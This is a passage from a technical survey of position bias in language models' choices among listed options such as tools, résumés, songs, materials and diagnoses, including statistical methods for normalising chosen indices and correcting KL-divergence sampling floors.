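| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |

The position bias mostly favored tools near the top of the list. If all of DeepSeek's excess choices went to the first tool, that tool would receive about 70% of requests instead of 20%. Tool providers often charge per request, so a place at the top of the list could be worth a lot of money.

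Position bias was usually strongest in groups where the model had no favorite tool. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that picks the same tool in all five rotations spreads its choices evenly over the positions. But the result also fits the evidence from pairs, where position decides the choice when the options differ little in merit.

The effect was much weaker in *CCD-Bench*, which offered ten responses to each cultural dilemma. Across 17 models combined, the first position received more than its share of choices for nine of the ten cultural groups. Cramér's V was between 0.05 and 0.09 for every group, on a scale from 0 for a perfectly even spread to 1 for complete concentration on one position. The researchers class these values as negligible.

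That label understates how much position matters for some of the responses. The Eastern European response, which had a wide gap between first and eighth place, was the least popular overall. The Nordic response was the most popular and depended least on its position. It was even chosen slightly more often in fourth place (12.7% of its choices) than in first (11.4%). Position seems to matter less for a response that models already like. Pooling the models can also hide opposite preferences between them.

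### Where people lean more than models

The strongest evidence that position bias is not inevitable comes from an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 13 models, each simulating 1,440 users with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Each simulated user saw a list of 48 song titles in a new random order and independently picked four songs whose lyrics they wanted to read.

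Most models chose almost evenly across all 48 positions. Only two small models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, slightly favoured positions near the top. Each model made 5,760 choices, so if position had no effect, each position would receive about 120, give or take about 11 by chance. A strong preference would therefore have been obvious. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are both more recent than most of the models in the résumé and tool studies.

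People favoured the top of the list far more strongly than the models did. The human data come from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which visitors to a website chose from 48 unknown songs. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people don't have the attention to go through the whole list, whereas a model processes every title before it answers. The visitors also listened to real songs and could stop whenever they liked, while the models saw only titles at this stage and had to pick exactly four. The gap may partly reflect these differences in design, but Hashemi and colleagues are probably right that attention is a large part of it.

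That human disadvantage should mostly disappear with only two options, because people can easily read two short texts but may never reach the last of 48 songs. Consistent with this, LechMazur refers to survey research on questions with two possible answers and says that people look less biased by order than the models in the story benchmark.

The even spread across titles also fits the idea that position matters most when the options are close. The models had strong favorites among the songs. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all songs equally popular) to nearly 1 (one song gets everything), averaged 0.45 for the models' final recommendations and 0.19 for people's downloads. The models made those recommendations after reading the lyrics, so they are only indirect evidence about the choice of titles. But if some titles stood out, position would have had less effect on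 that choice.

The experiment had no swap test, so the order may still have affected individual choices. But it does show that long lists don't always give the first items a large advantage.

### Early, late or middle

A preference for early options is the most common result. It appeared in 21 of the 22 models that chose between CVs, and also when models chose tools and, mildly, in the cultural dilemmas. But the exceptions are too large to treat as noise. GPT-3.5 chose the second film summary nine times out of ten in one run, and all four models that Yin and colleagues tested preferred the second option when both were poor.

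The direction of the bias isn't fixed for a given model either. GPT-4o-mini always chose the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones, and it usually chose the middle one of three when quality was below the top level. With 48 song titles, it only slightly favoured those near the top. DeepSeek V3.2 was among the steadiest judges of stories, but its experimental version had the strongest position bias of the seven models tested on choosing tools. A company that tested DeepSeek only on stories could be badly misled about how much list order affects its choice of tools.

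## How is the preference measured by normalising the chosen index?

The lists in these experiments range from two CVs to 48 songs. Fifth place is the end of a list of five but close to the top of a list of 50, so combining raw positions from lists of different lengths gives misleading totals. Suppose a model chooses from 100 lists of five applicants and 100 lists of 50, all in random order, and position has no effect on it. All 100 choices from the short lists fall on positions 1 to 5, and so do about 10 of the choices from the long lists. These make up about 55% of all choices, which looks like a strong preference for early candidates, but only because half of the lists end at position 5.

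Researchers normalise the chosen index by rescaling it so that every list runs from about 0 to about 1. Without this, the average index mostly reflects how long the lists were. With $K$ options, a model that ignores position has an average index of $(K+1)/2$, which is 3 for the short lists and 25.5 for the long ones.

### Three ways to rescale an index

For a chosen index $i$ among $K$ options, three formulas seem equally natural:

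$$\frac{i}{K}, \qquad \frac{i-1}{K-1}, \qquad \frac{i-\tfrac12}{K}$$

They give different averages when position has no influence. Each index then has probability $1/K$, and the numbers from 1 to $K$ add up to $K(K+1)/2$, so the average index is $(K+1)/2$. Putting this into the formulas gives

$$E\left[\frac{i}{K}\right] = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2K}, \qquad E\left[\frac{i-1}{K-1}\right] = \frac12, \qquad E\left[\frac{i-\tfrac12}{K}\right] = \frac12$$

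Dividing by $K$ therefore pushes the average above one half, and the error is largest for short lists. With two options, the possible values are 0.5 and 1, so a model that picks each equally often averages 0.75. With four options, it averages 0.625. A reader who expects 0.5 would see a preference for late candidates where there is none. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) divides by $K$ for logic formulas, where 100 variables would shift the average by only 0.005.

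The formula $(i-1)/(K-1)$ is the easiest to read because the first option is always 0 and the last is always 1. (It is undefined for a list of one, which offers no choice anyway.) But its spread depends on the length of the list. The variance of a uniform index is $(K^2-1)/12$, and dividing by $(K-1)^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{i-1}{K-1}\right] = \frac{K+1}{12(K-1)}$$

The midpoint formula $(i-\tfrac12)/K$ has the opposite problem, since its variance, $(K^2-1)/(12K^2)$, is too small for short lists. A perfectly even spread between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and both formulas approach it only as the lists grow:

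| Options | Mean of $i/K$ | Variance of $(i-1)/(K-1)$ | Variance of $(i-\tfrac12)/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.085 | 0.083 |

The difference in spread matters when a study pools short lists. If a model chooses at random from equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five options, 32% of its choices fall at exactly 0 under $(i-1)/(K-1)$ and another 32% at exactly 1. This happens because the first and last options make up most of the options in these lists, whereas the same pattern in long lists would show a strong preference for both ends.

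Weather forecasters solved this problem some time ago. They run a forecast many times with slight variations and check where the actual temperature ranks among the results. If the forecasts are reliable, every rank is equally likely, just as every position is for a model that ignores order. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, shows how to put forecasts with different numbers of runs on the same scale by adding a random number. In the notation used here, the formula is

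$$z = \frac{i-1+U}{K}$$

where $U$ is drawn afresh for each choice, evenly between 0 and 1. With four options, someone who sees the model choose the second one would record a random value between 0.25 and 0.5. Each option gets a quarter of the scale and the quarters don't overlap. If the model chooses each option equally often, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the length of the list. The mean is then exactly 1/2 and the variance exactly 1/12. Feng, Sadeghpour and Li (2017), in *Randomized Predictive P-values*, prove a corresponding result for checking statistical models of discrete data.

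Drawing a random point adds a little noise, so two people who analyze the same choices will get slightly different values. For a chart, they can avoid this by spreading each choice evenly over its part of the scale. The randomised formula is the best of the four for pooling lists of different lengths, especially short ones. For lists of similar length, $(i-1)/(K-1)$ is fine as long as the baseline accounts for length.

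### What the average hides

A model that picks only the first and last options, equally often, has an average normalised index of 0.5. So do a model that always picks the middle option and one that ignores position. Their variances differ in long lists, at 0.25 for the first model, 0 for the second and about 0.083 for the third. But the average and variance can't describe every pattern, such as a peak at the third option. Lin and colleagues therefore report the distribution of chosen positions alongside the average, and compare both with the positions of the correct answers.

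A histogram shows the whole pattern by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counting the choices in each. A downward slope from left to right means primacy, and an upward slope means recency. A U shape means the model prefers both ends, and a hump means it prefers the middle.

The number of bins can itself create patterns in the histogram. With three options and two bins, the middle option has to go into one of the bins, which then receives two thirds of all choices even if the model chooses evenly. The randomised formula removes this problem by splitting the middle option's choices between the bins. Chance still makes the histogram look uneven, especially with more bins. Heinrich asked more than 15 statisticians to judge 432 histograms by eye and used their answers to estimate how often people see patterns that aren't there. With 100 choices and more than nine bins, a viewer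 would wrongly reject an even distribution over a third of the time.

Normalising is unnecessary when every list has the same length, as with the 48 songs, and it can't make different layouts comparable. In one part of the Music Lab experiment, people saw the songs in a grid with several columns, so Hashemi and colleagues left those human choices out of their plot of positions.

A flat histogram can still hide opposite preferences that cancel out, so a study needs a flip rate as well.

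### KL divergence and its floors

Researchers often reduce a histogram to one number so they can compare many models. Measures that work well for a fixed number of options can be hard to compare across lists of different lengths. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* uses the summed deviation from an even split and the standard deviation relative to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options. For a model that always picks the same position, these equal $2(1-1/K)$ and $\sqrt{K-1}$. The second is 1 with two options, 1.73 with four and 3 with ten, so a score of 1 is the worst possible bias with two options but a moderate one with longer lists.

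The KL divergence compares the observed distribution with a reference distribution. If $q_b$ is the share of choices in bin $b$ and there are $B$ equal bins, its distance from an even spread is

$$D = \sum_{b=1}^{B} q_b \ln(B\,q_b)$$

Empty bins add nothing to the sum. The result, in nats, is 0 for an even histogram and $\ln B$ if all choices fall into one bin.

Most people will find $e^{-D}$ easier to interpret than a value in nats. If a model chooses evenly from one quarter of the list and never from the rest, $D = \ln 4 = 1.39$ and $e^{-1.39} = 0.25$. So $e^{-D}$ can be read as the share of the list that the model effectively uses. A model with a value of 0.25 may still sometimes choose from anywhere in the list, but its choices are as concentrated as if it chose evenly from only a quarter. The measure doesn't show which part of the list the model favours, so choosing evenly from only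 the first quarter gives the same value as choosing evenly from only the last.

Chance makes every histogram slightly uneven, so the KL divergence is above zero even for a model that ignores position. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* derives how large it is on average, and the argument is short. For small deviations from the even share $u = 1/B$,

$$D \approx \sum_b \frac{(q_b-u)^2}{2u}$$

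With $N$ independent choices, the squared deviation in each bin averages $u(1-u)/N$. The sum then averages

$$\frac{B-1}{2N}$$

This distortion is the sampling floor. It grows with the number of categories, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) also notes. With 150 bins, the floor is about 0.07 nats for 1,000 choices and about 0.75 nats for 100 choices, which is enough to make an unbiased model look as if it used only half the list.

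The formula needs many more choices than bins, a condition that *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) analyzes in detail. For 15 choices and 150 bins, the formula gives nearly 5 nats, but 15 choices in 15 different bins produce a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. When there are so few choices relative to bins, it is better to simulate random choices and measure their KL divergence.

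The same calculation gives a test of uniformity. If position has no influence, $2ND$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, and with ten bins it exceeds 16.9 only one time in 20. Suppose 200 choices fall into ten bins with counts of 34, 25, 20, 18, 17, 16, 16, 17, 18 and 19. The first bin has 70% more than the expected 20, but $D$ is 0.031 and $2ND$ is 12.4, which is below 16.9, so the test does not reject uniformity.

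The average normalised index does show a preference. It is about 0.45, and with 200 choices it should typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.02 by chance. A difference at least this large, two and a half times the typical one, would occur by chance in a little over 1 in 100 samples. The KL test is less sensitive to a steady lean in one direction because it responds to any kind of unevenness. A study of whether a model prefers early or late candidates should therefore test the average as well. If all lists have the same length, Heinrich advises testing the original positions, because merging them into fewer bins loses information.

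### Choosing the next material to test

The floors matter a great deal in the most detailed study to use a normalised index. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) had models search for the best material in a collection whose properties were known but hidden from them. Laboratories face this problem whenever each measurement is expensive.

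Each run began with one measured material. The model saw the results so far and a numbered list of the untested materials, and replied with a single number. It then learned the measured value of its choice, and the process continued until it found the best material. There were four tasks:

- Kerr rotation, a measure of how a magnetic film changes reflected light, for 921 mixtures of iron, cobalt and nickel
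- coercivity, the resistance to losing magnetisation, for the same 921 mixtures
- the strength of 312 steels
- electrostrain, or how much a ceramic deforms in an electric field, for 81 ceramics

The five models were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3.5 (27, 35 and 397 billion parameters). All of them answered with greedy decoding and thinking switched off, so the results don't cover models that reason before answering.

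In whole-pool selection, the model received all the remaining materials at once. In tournament selection, the software split them at random into groups of 20, the model picked a winner from each group, and the winners went into new groups until one was left. A single tournament step with 920 materials takes 50 requests.

Demir and colleagues compared the models with random selection and with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value of each untested material and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then chose the material with the largest expected improvement over the best one found so far. These are the average numbers of steps needed to find the best material, over 25 starting points (1,000 for random selection). For the language models, the first number is for whole-pool selection and the second for tournaments:

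| Method | Kerr rotation | Coercivity | Steel strength | Electrostrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |
| Gaussian process | 8 | 92 | 43 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 13 | 210 / 390 | 44 / 78 | 14 / 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 / 14 | 195 / 469 | 48 / 65 | 19 / 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46 / 22 | 290 / 380 | 50 / 53 | 28 / 20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23* / 14 | 258* / 179* | 53* / 82 | 17 / 15 |
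| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 111 / 17 | 236 / 242 | 88 / 33 | 14 / 12 |

*To save computing time, the researchers used groups of 300 in place of the whole pool, or groups of 32 in place of 20.*

With whole-pool selection, every model beat random selection on every task, so the choices depended on content. Most models still beat random selection on the steel task when the prompt hid the names of the elements and the purpose of the search. The Gaussian process beat every language model on Kerr rotation and coercivity, and only DeepSeek's tournament beat it on steel. On electrostrain, the Gaussian process did little better than random selection when it used all 15 features, so the researchers limited it to the composition of the ceramics, but several language models still beat it.

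Tournaments helped every model on Kerr rotation, but DeepSeek far more than the others, cutting its search from 111 steps to 17. On coercivity, they made three of the five models much worse. Qwen3.5-27B needed 469 steps, more than random selection did. So showing a model fewer candidates at a time doesn't reliably improve its choices. Demir and colleagues suggest that some tasks benefit from seeing more of the pool at once.

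### Whether the list was reshuffled

In a search with many steps, it matters how often the list is shuffled as well as whether its order is random. A single shuffle at the start would be enough to give a model that ignores position an even spread of choices, but it could work very badly for a biased model. If a model chose only from the first 100 places of a fixed list of 921, the best material would move up one place per step and would take 366 steps, on average, to reach the first 100. With a new shuffle before every step, it would be in the first 100 about one time in nine.

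Tournaments used a new random order at every step and within every group. For whole-pool selection, Demir and colleagues say only that the list was in random order, but they also describe this method as a tournament with a single group, which implies a new shuffle each time. DeepSeek's 111 steps on Kerr rotation are consistent with this, since a strong preference for the start of a fixed list would probably have made it take more steps.

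Each material's number always matched its place in the list, so the experiment can't separate a preference for early places from a preference for low numbers.

### Recomputing the bias

Demir and colleagues normalised each chosen index $i$ to $(i-1)/(K-1)$, because the list of $K$ options became shorter with every step. For whole-pool selection, they used only choices made before more than 100 materials had left the pool, and for tournaments, only groups of the full size. They sorted the values into 150 bins and computed the KL divergence. On the steel task, for example, the divergence for Gemma was 1.02 for whole-pool selection and 2.11 for tournaments, so at face value the tournaments roughly doubled the bias.

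They did nothing of the kind. In a group of 20, the normalised index can take only 20 values, which fall into 20 of the 150 bins. The other 130 bins stay empty whatever the model does. Perfectly even choice therefore gives

$$D = \ln\frac{150}{20} = 2.01$$

The reported values for groups of 20 range from 2.02 to 2.35, and nearly all of each value comes from the binning. Demir and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of selection directly, and their histograms correctly show less bias in small groups, but their table gives no baseline. Each of the 20 places has its own bin, so subtracting $\ln(150/20)$ from the reported value gives the exact KL divergence over the 20 places. For groups of 32, the amount to subtract is $\ln(150/32)$, or 1.54. The randomised formula would have avoided the binning error.

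The next table converts the values into the share of the list effectively used, in percent, with whole-pool selection first and tournaments second. Only the tournament values include the correction:

| Model | Kerr rotation | Coercivity | Steel strength | Electrostrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 11 / 99 | 20 / 94 | 36 / 91 | 37 / 77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 / 98 | 11 / 96 | 43 / 98 | 39 / 92 |
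| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 / 94 | 19 / 80 | 47 / 90 | 28 / 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | – / 96 | – / 74* | 26* / 94 | 35 / 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 / 87 | 8 / 72 | 23 / 89 | 26 / 76 |

In groups of 20, most models spread their choices almost evenly. Gemma's value on Kerr rotation equals, within rounding, the value for perfectly even choice. DeepSeek has the lowest tournament share of any model on every task, but even its 72% on coercivity indicates a mild bias compared with its 8% when it saw the whole pool.

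Sampling error can't explain the low whole-pool shares on the three larger tasks. Gemma made about 1,100 choices on the steel task, so the sampling floor is about 0.07 nats, compared with a reported 1.02 nats. Correcting for this floor would raise the share from 36% to about 39%.

The electrostrain values are less reliable. Gemma needed only about 14 steps per run, which gives about 360 choices for 150 bins, so the floor is about 0.2 nats. A list of at most 80 ceramics also can't fill 150 bins, which alone would add 0.63 nats if every list had exactly 80. The lists shrank during each run, which spreads the values over more bins, so the true error is probably smaller. Still, real bias may account for only part of the reported values of 0.93 to 1.36.

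The starred 26% for Qwen3.5-397B on steel is also doubtful. If the researchers counted only full groups of 300, as they did in the other tournaments, about 12 steps per run qualified. That would leave about 300 choices and a floor of 0.25 nats.

The KL divergence doesn't show which part of the list a model prefers, but histograms for the steel task show this for two models. Gemma chose from much of the list, with a few peaks. DeepSeek chose mostly near the beginning and almost never beyond the first 100 places, although its lists had between 212 and 311. If it had chosen evenly, more than half of its picks would have been beyond the first 100. Its effective share of 23% corresponds to about 60 places, so it also favored some of the first 100 over others. Demir and colleagues published only the KL values for the three Qwen models, so the direction of these models' bias on this task is unknown.

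DeepSeek's results also point to a weakness of normalising. Its effective share was much smaller on the two tasks with 921 materials than on the steel task, but 7% or 8% of 921 places is still about 65 to 75, so the number of places hardly changed when the list became three times as long. The tasks differ in more than length, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, DeepSeek prefers a stretch of fixed length, and the normalised index puts the end of that stretch at a different point for each list length. Anyone pooling lists of very different lengths should therefore plot the short and long ones separately first.

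## What happens when there are dozens or hundreds of candidates?

As lists get longer, models make more mistakes, and many models choose far too often from the early part of the list. The materials search couldn't show whether models prefer early places or low numbers, because each candidate's number always matched its place in the list. Lin and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with lists of up to 160 candidates, and up to 640 in one task.

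In one study, open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families received a question and a numbered list with exactly one correct candidate. The six tasks included finding the right passage for a question that draws on several texts (HotpotQA), choosing a diagnosis for a hospital patient (MIMIC) and classifying scientific papers (arXiv). Accuracy fell in every task as the list grew.

### More candidates, more mistakes

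Part of this fall is to be expected, because a list of 160 offers 159 ways to be wrong and a list of five only four. Suppose a model has the same small chance of falling for each wrong candidate, independently of the others. Its accuracy with $K$ candidates then follows from its accuracy with five:

$$A_K = A_5^{(K-1)/4}$$

The last column of the table shows what this formula predicts for 160 candidates. All figures are percentages.

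| Task | Model | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | 160, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Phi-4-mini | 88.0 | 28.7 | 0.6 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3 | 62.2 | 14.8 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-30B | 99.3 | 91.2 | 75.6 |
| MIMIC | Phi-4-mini | 85.0 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| MIMIC | GPT-5.4 | 98.5 | 77.5 | 54.8 |

Every model did better than the formula predicts, probably because mistakes cluster on hard questions. The fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence of position bias by itself, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to choose from a long list. With 640 possible diagnoses, GPT-5.4 was right 49.0% of the time, Qwen3-30B about 9% and Llama-3.1-8B about 2%.

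Lin and colleagues also tried step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, worked examples and comparing candidates two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but it still fell as the list grew.

### Where the choices fall

The positions of the choices are better evidence. For the diagnosis task with 160 candidates, Lin and colleagues divided the list into five parts of 32 and counted the choices in each. The last column gives an estimate of the average normalised index, which assumes that every choice fell in the middle of its part.

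| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 0.35 |

The correct answers were spread evenly over the list, so the baseline is 20% for each fifth if the wrong candidates were in random order. If the most tempting ones came first, even an unbiased model would make more of its mistakes there. With 200 questions, chance typically moves a share of 20% by about three percentage points, far too little to explain even Qwen3-30B's 46%.

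Qwen3-30B could not have shown such a strong preference for one part of the list on HotpotQA. It was right 91% of the time, so its correct choices alone put about 18% of all choices in each fifth of the list. An easy task can hide position bias in long lists, just as it can in four-option exams.

Lin and colleagues found that the bias towards early candidates grew as the list got longer. This may be partly because longer lists led to more mistakes. If Phi-4-mini's few correct diagnoses with 160 candidates were spread evenly, about 74% of its mistakes must have fallen in the first fifth of the list. With five candidates, the model was right 85% of the time, so even if 74% of its mistakes had gone to the first candidate, that candidate would have received about 28% of all choices. The first fifth's share of choices could therefore rise from 28% with five candidates to 69% with 160, even if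 the same proportion of mistakes fell there. To show that the preference itself grows, a study would have to compare only the mistakes at each list length.

### Length, number or position?

Longer lists also make longer prompts, and the added length alone may lower accuracy. With 160 candidates, the prompts for HotpotQA and MIMIC averaged about 14,000 and 19,000 tokens. To test the effect of length, Lin and colleagues kept the candidates the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, this changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by no more than two points. On MIMIC, it lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points, still much less than adding candidates did.

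The test is somewhat easier than choosing among real candidates. The added text was less than half as long as the longest diagnosis prompts. It was also much easier to ignore than real candidates, because it was one short passage, repeated many times, that included a statement that it had nothing to do with the question.

Another test made the wrong diagnoses longer instead of adding more of them. This lengthened the prompt for 160 candidates from about 13,000 to 20,000 tokens, but it did not consistently lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as extra candidates did. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that length alone explains the drop in accuracy.

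In both tests, candidate 1 was still at the top, so neither separates the effect of position from the effect of number. Lin and colleagues therefore numbered the candidates in reverse, so a list of 160 began with number 160 and ended with number 1. The models' choices stayed near the beginning of the list on HotpotQA, MIMIC and arXiv, whereas a preference for low numbers should have moved them to the end.

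This result shows that position had more influence than number, but number may still have had some. Let $p$ be the pull of early positions and $n$ the pull of low numbers. The total pull towards the front is $p+n$ in the ordinary list, where the two effects add, and $p-n$ in the reversed list, where they oppose each other. A preference for the front of the reversed list therefore means that $p$ is larger than $n$. Estimating $n$ requires comparing the strength of the preference in the two lists.

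The finding applies to the open models in the study, most of them fairly small. For GPT-5.4, Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, so its mistakes with 640 diagnoses could be spread evenly over the list. The finding also applies only to lists in which the numbers mean nothing, unlike the variables of a logic formula.

Reversing the numbers is especially useful when the candidates are long, because removing the labels would require the model to answer with a candidate's full text. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is impractical for résumés.

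### Moving the correct answer down the list

The most direct evidence comes from moving the correct answer and changing nothing else. Lin and colleagues first gave the model a list of only wrong candidates and recorded which one it chose. They then inserted the correct answer at different positions and checked each time whether the model switched to it.

With 80 candidates on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to keep the candidate it already favored when the correct answer appeared later in the list. The probability it gave to the correct answer fell steadily as that answer moved down the list. The same happened on arXiv with several other models, although the stronger ones sometimes recovered slightly when the correct answer came near the end. The wrong candidates never changed, so their order cannot explain the result.

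Lin and colleagues describe this as a growing difficulty in overturning earlier preferences, which suggests that the model settles on a favorite as it reads and then rarely switches. The results fit a simpler explanation just as well, in which each candidate's score is its merit plus a bonus that shrinks with every place down the list. Moving the correct answer down lowers its score, so the old favorite wins more often even if the model never settled on it while reading. The two explanations imply different results near the favorite's own position. If the model settles on a favorite, a correct answer should do much worse just after it than just before it, whereas a position bonus would produce only a small difference. The steady decline looks more like a bonus, but averaging over favorites at many different positions could also smooth out a sudden drop.

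Lin and colleagues also tested whether the models chose early candidates because they paid more attention to them. Attention determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text when it processes or produces a token. With 80 candidates on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later candidates, yet both mostly chose early ones. Attention plots are therefore a poor guide to which candidates a model will favor.

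Step-by-step reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate but, unlike on four-option exam questions, did little to reduce its bias towards early candidates. Comparing the candidates in small groups, or in several orders, reduced the bias more.

### Picking letters and numbers in 2024

In an early study of list length, *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, Eicher and Irgolič (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant 1.2 to pick three items from a random list of letters or numbers. There was no correct answer. The lists had 5, 10, 15, 20 or 26 items, with 1,000 trials per condition.

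GPT-3.5 Turbo often returned the first three items in their original order. By chance, this would happen in one of 60 trials with five items and one of 15,600 with 26. In its other answers, the rate at which it chose items fell fairly steadily from the first position to the last in lists of five. In longer lists, it chose items at both ends slightly more often than those in the middle.

Claude Instant, by contrast, avoided the first position in short lists and favored the third, and its preference for the third grew stronger in longer lists. It also avoided the last position. Testing only for a preference for the first item would have missed most of this.

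When the items were numbers instead of letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually returned the first three less often, while Claude Instant avoided the first position more strongly and favored the third less. Claude Instant also had strong preferences for and against particular items, and in long lists it almost never picked certain letters. These models are long outdated, but the experiment shows that position and symbol preferences can occur together, and that changing the symbols can change the apparent effect of position.

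### Recommendation lists

Recommendation systems often use a fast conventional program to select a few dozen films or products, which a language model then ranks for a particular user. In *Beyond Utility*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on lists of 20 items, each including the one item the user had chosen next. Most models ranked this item less accurately the further down the list it appeared. The exception was Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which gave fairly stable results for beauty products, sports goods and films but showed a bias towards later items in music.

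Longer lists make rankings less stable. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rank the same films twice, with the input list reversed the second time. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way. Tau fell from 0.67 for 10 films to 0.47 for 30, so about 84% of pairs kept their order in the short lists and 74% in the long ones. Some of the disagreement is probably random, because the model's answers were sampled.

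The same researchers later removed this randomness by ranking candidates according to the probabilities of their labels. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) measured how often a film at each position ranked in the top five. If position had no effect, the rate would be 33% for lists of 15, 20% for lists of 25 and 10% for lists of 50. With Llama-3.2-3B, films near the start of the list made the top five less often than later ones at all three lengths.

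Lin and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Llama-3.2-3B on scientific papers. Correct answers had less influence the later they appeared. The two studies differ in task and method, since one used the top five of a ranking and the other a single choice. Still, even for one small model, position bias in a long list doesn't always favor the same end.

Bito and colleagues also found that rankings can be very unstable even when positions fare evenly on average. One correction method made Llama-3.2-3B's top-five rates much more even across positions. But with 25 films, it also lowered the average tau between rankings from different input orders from 0.64 to 0.12. At 0.12, two rankings agree on only 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

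### Stronger models and thinking models

Some recent models hardly favor early candidates at all, even in a list of 100. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 100 Korean sentences. They used 30 incorrect sentences and tested each 1,000 times per list length, with new correct sentences and a new order each time. These are the results for the harder version of the task, in which the correct sentences could be of any difficulty:

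| Model | Accuracy, 4 sentences | Accuracy, 100 sentences | Excess choices in first 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 2.5 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 points |

The excess is the share of choices in the first ten places minus the share of correct answers there. With 100 sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so its errors could easily have revealed a preference, but its choices were spread almost like the correct answers. This is much better evidence of low position bias than a high exam score. HyperCLOVAX-Think is built for reasoning, but more than half of its choices fell in the first ten places. A model known for reasoning can therefore still have position bias, though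 every model in this test had to reply with just a number.

A.X-4.0 had the opposite weakness. Its accuracy rose by about three points each time the incorrect sentence moved down by a tenth of the list, although its total for the first ten places looked normal.

Lee and Son were right to compare choices with the actual positions of the correct answers, because those positions were less evenly spread than random shuffling would usually produce. In the easier version, Gemini 3 Pro was right 99% of the time but made only 12% of its choices in the first 20 places, so at most about 13% of the correct answers can have been there. If its choices had been compared with an even spread, which would put 20% of the correct answers in those places, an almost perfect model would have seemed to avoid the front of the list.

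A list of 100 doesn't always produce a strong position bias. With easier sentences around the error, the excess fell to 9.1 points for HyperCLOVAX-Think and 1.9 for EXAONE-4.0. As with pairs of résumés or stories, position mattered most when the candidates were hard to tell apart.

Irrelevant text made little difference to the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, which supports Lin and colleagues' view that length is not the main problem. But irrelevant English text made HyperCLOVAX-Think perform worse. In the easier version, a passage about astronomy lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 65% and nearly doubled its excess in the first ten places, to 17.7 points.

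Thinking models can also favor early candidates in recommendation lists. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on musical instrument recommendations, placing the right product at position 1, 10 or 20 and leaving the other candidates unchanged. The model ranked the right product noticeably higher when it came first.

A long list can produce less bias than a short one if the task is different. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 chose among eight products and strongly favored those near the top. By the study's estimate, it was about 7.5 times as likely to choose a product in first place as an otherwise equal one in eighth. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread its choices almost evenly over 48 song titles in the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. Most models' choices in that experiment stayed nearly even when each title also showed how many earlier simulated users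 had recommended the song, as long as the order was random.

Hashemi and colleagues also sorted the titles by popularity, as many websites do. They warn that even a slight preference for the top of the list could then reinforce itself, because a song that happens to be near the top early on gets more recommendations and stays there.

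## What do models' choices of variables in logic formulas show?

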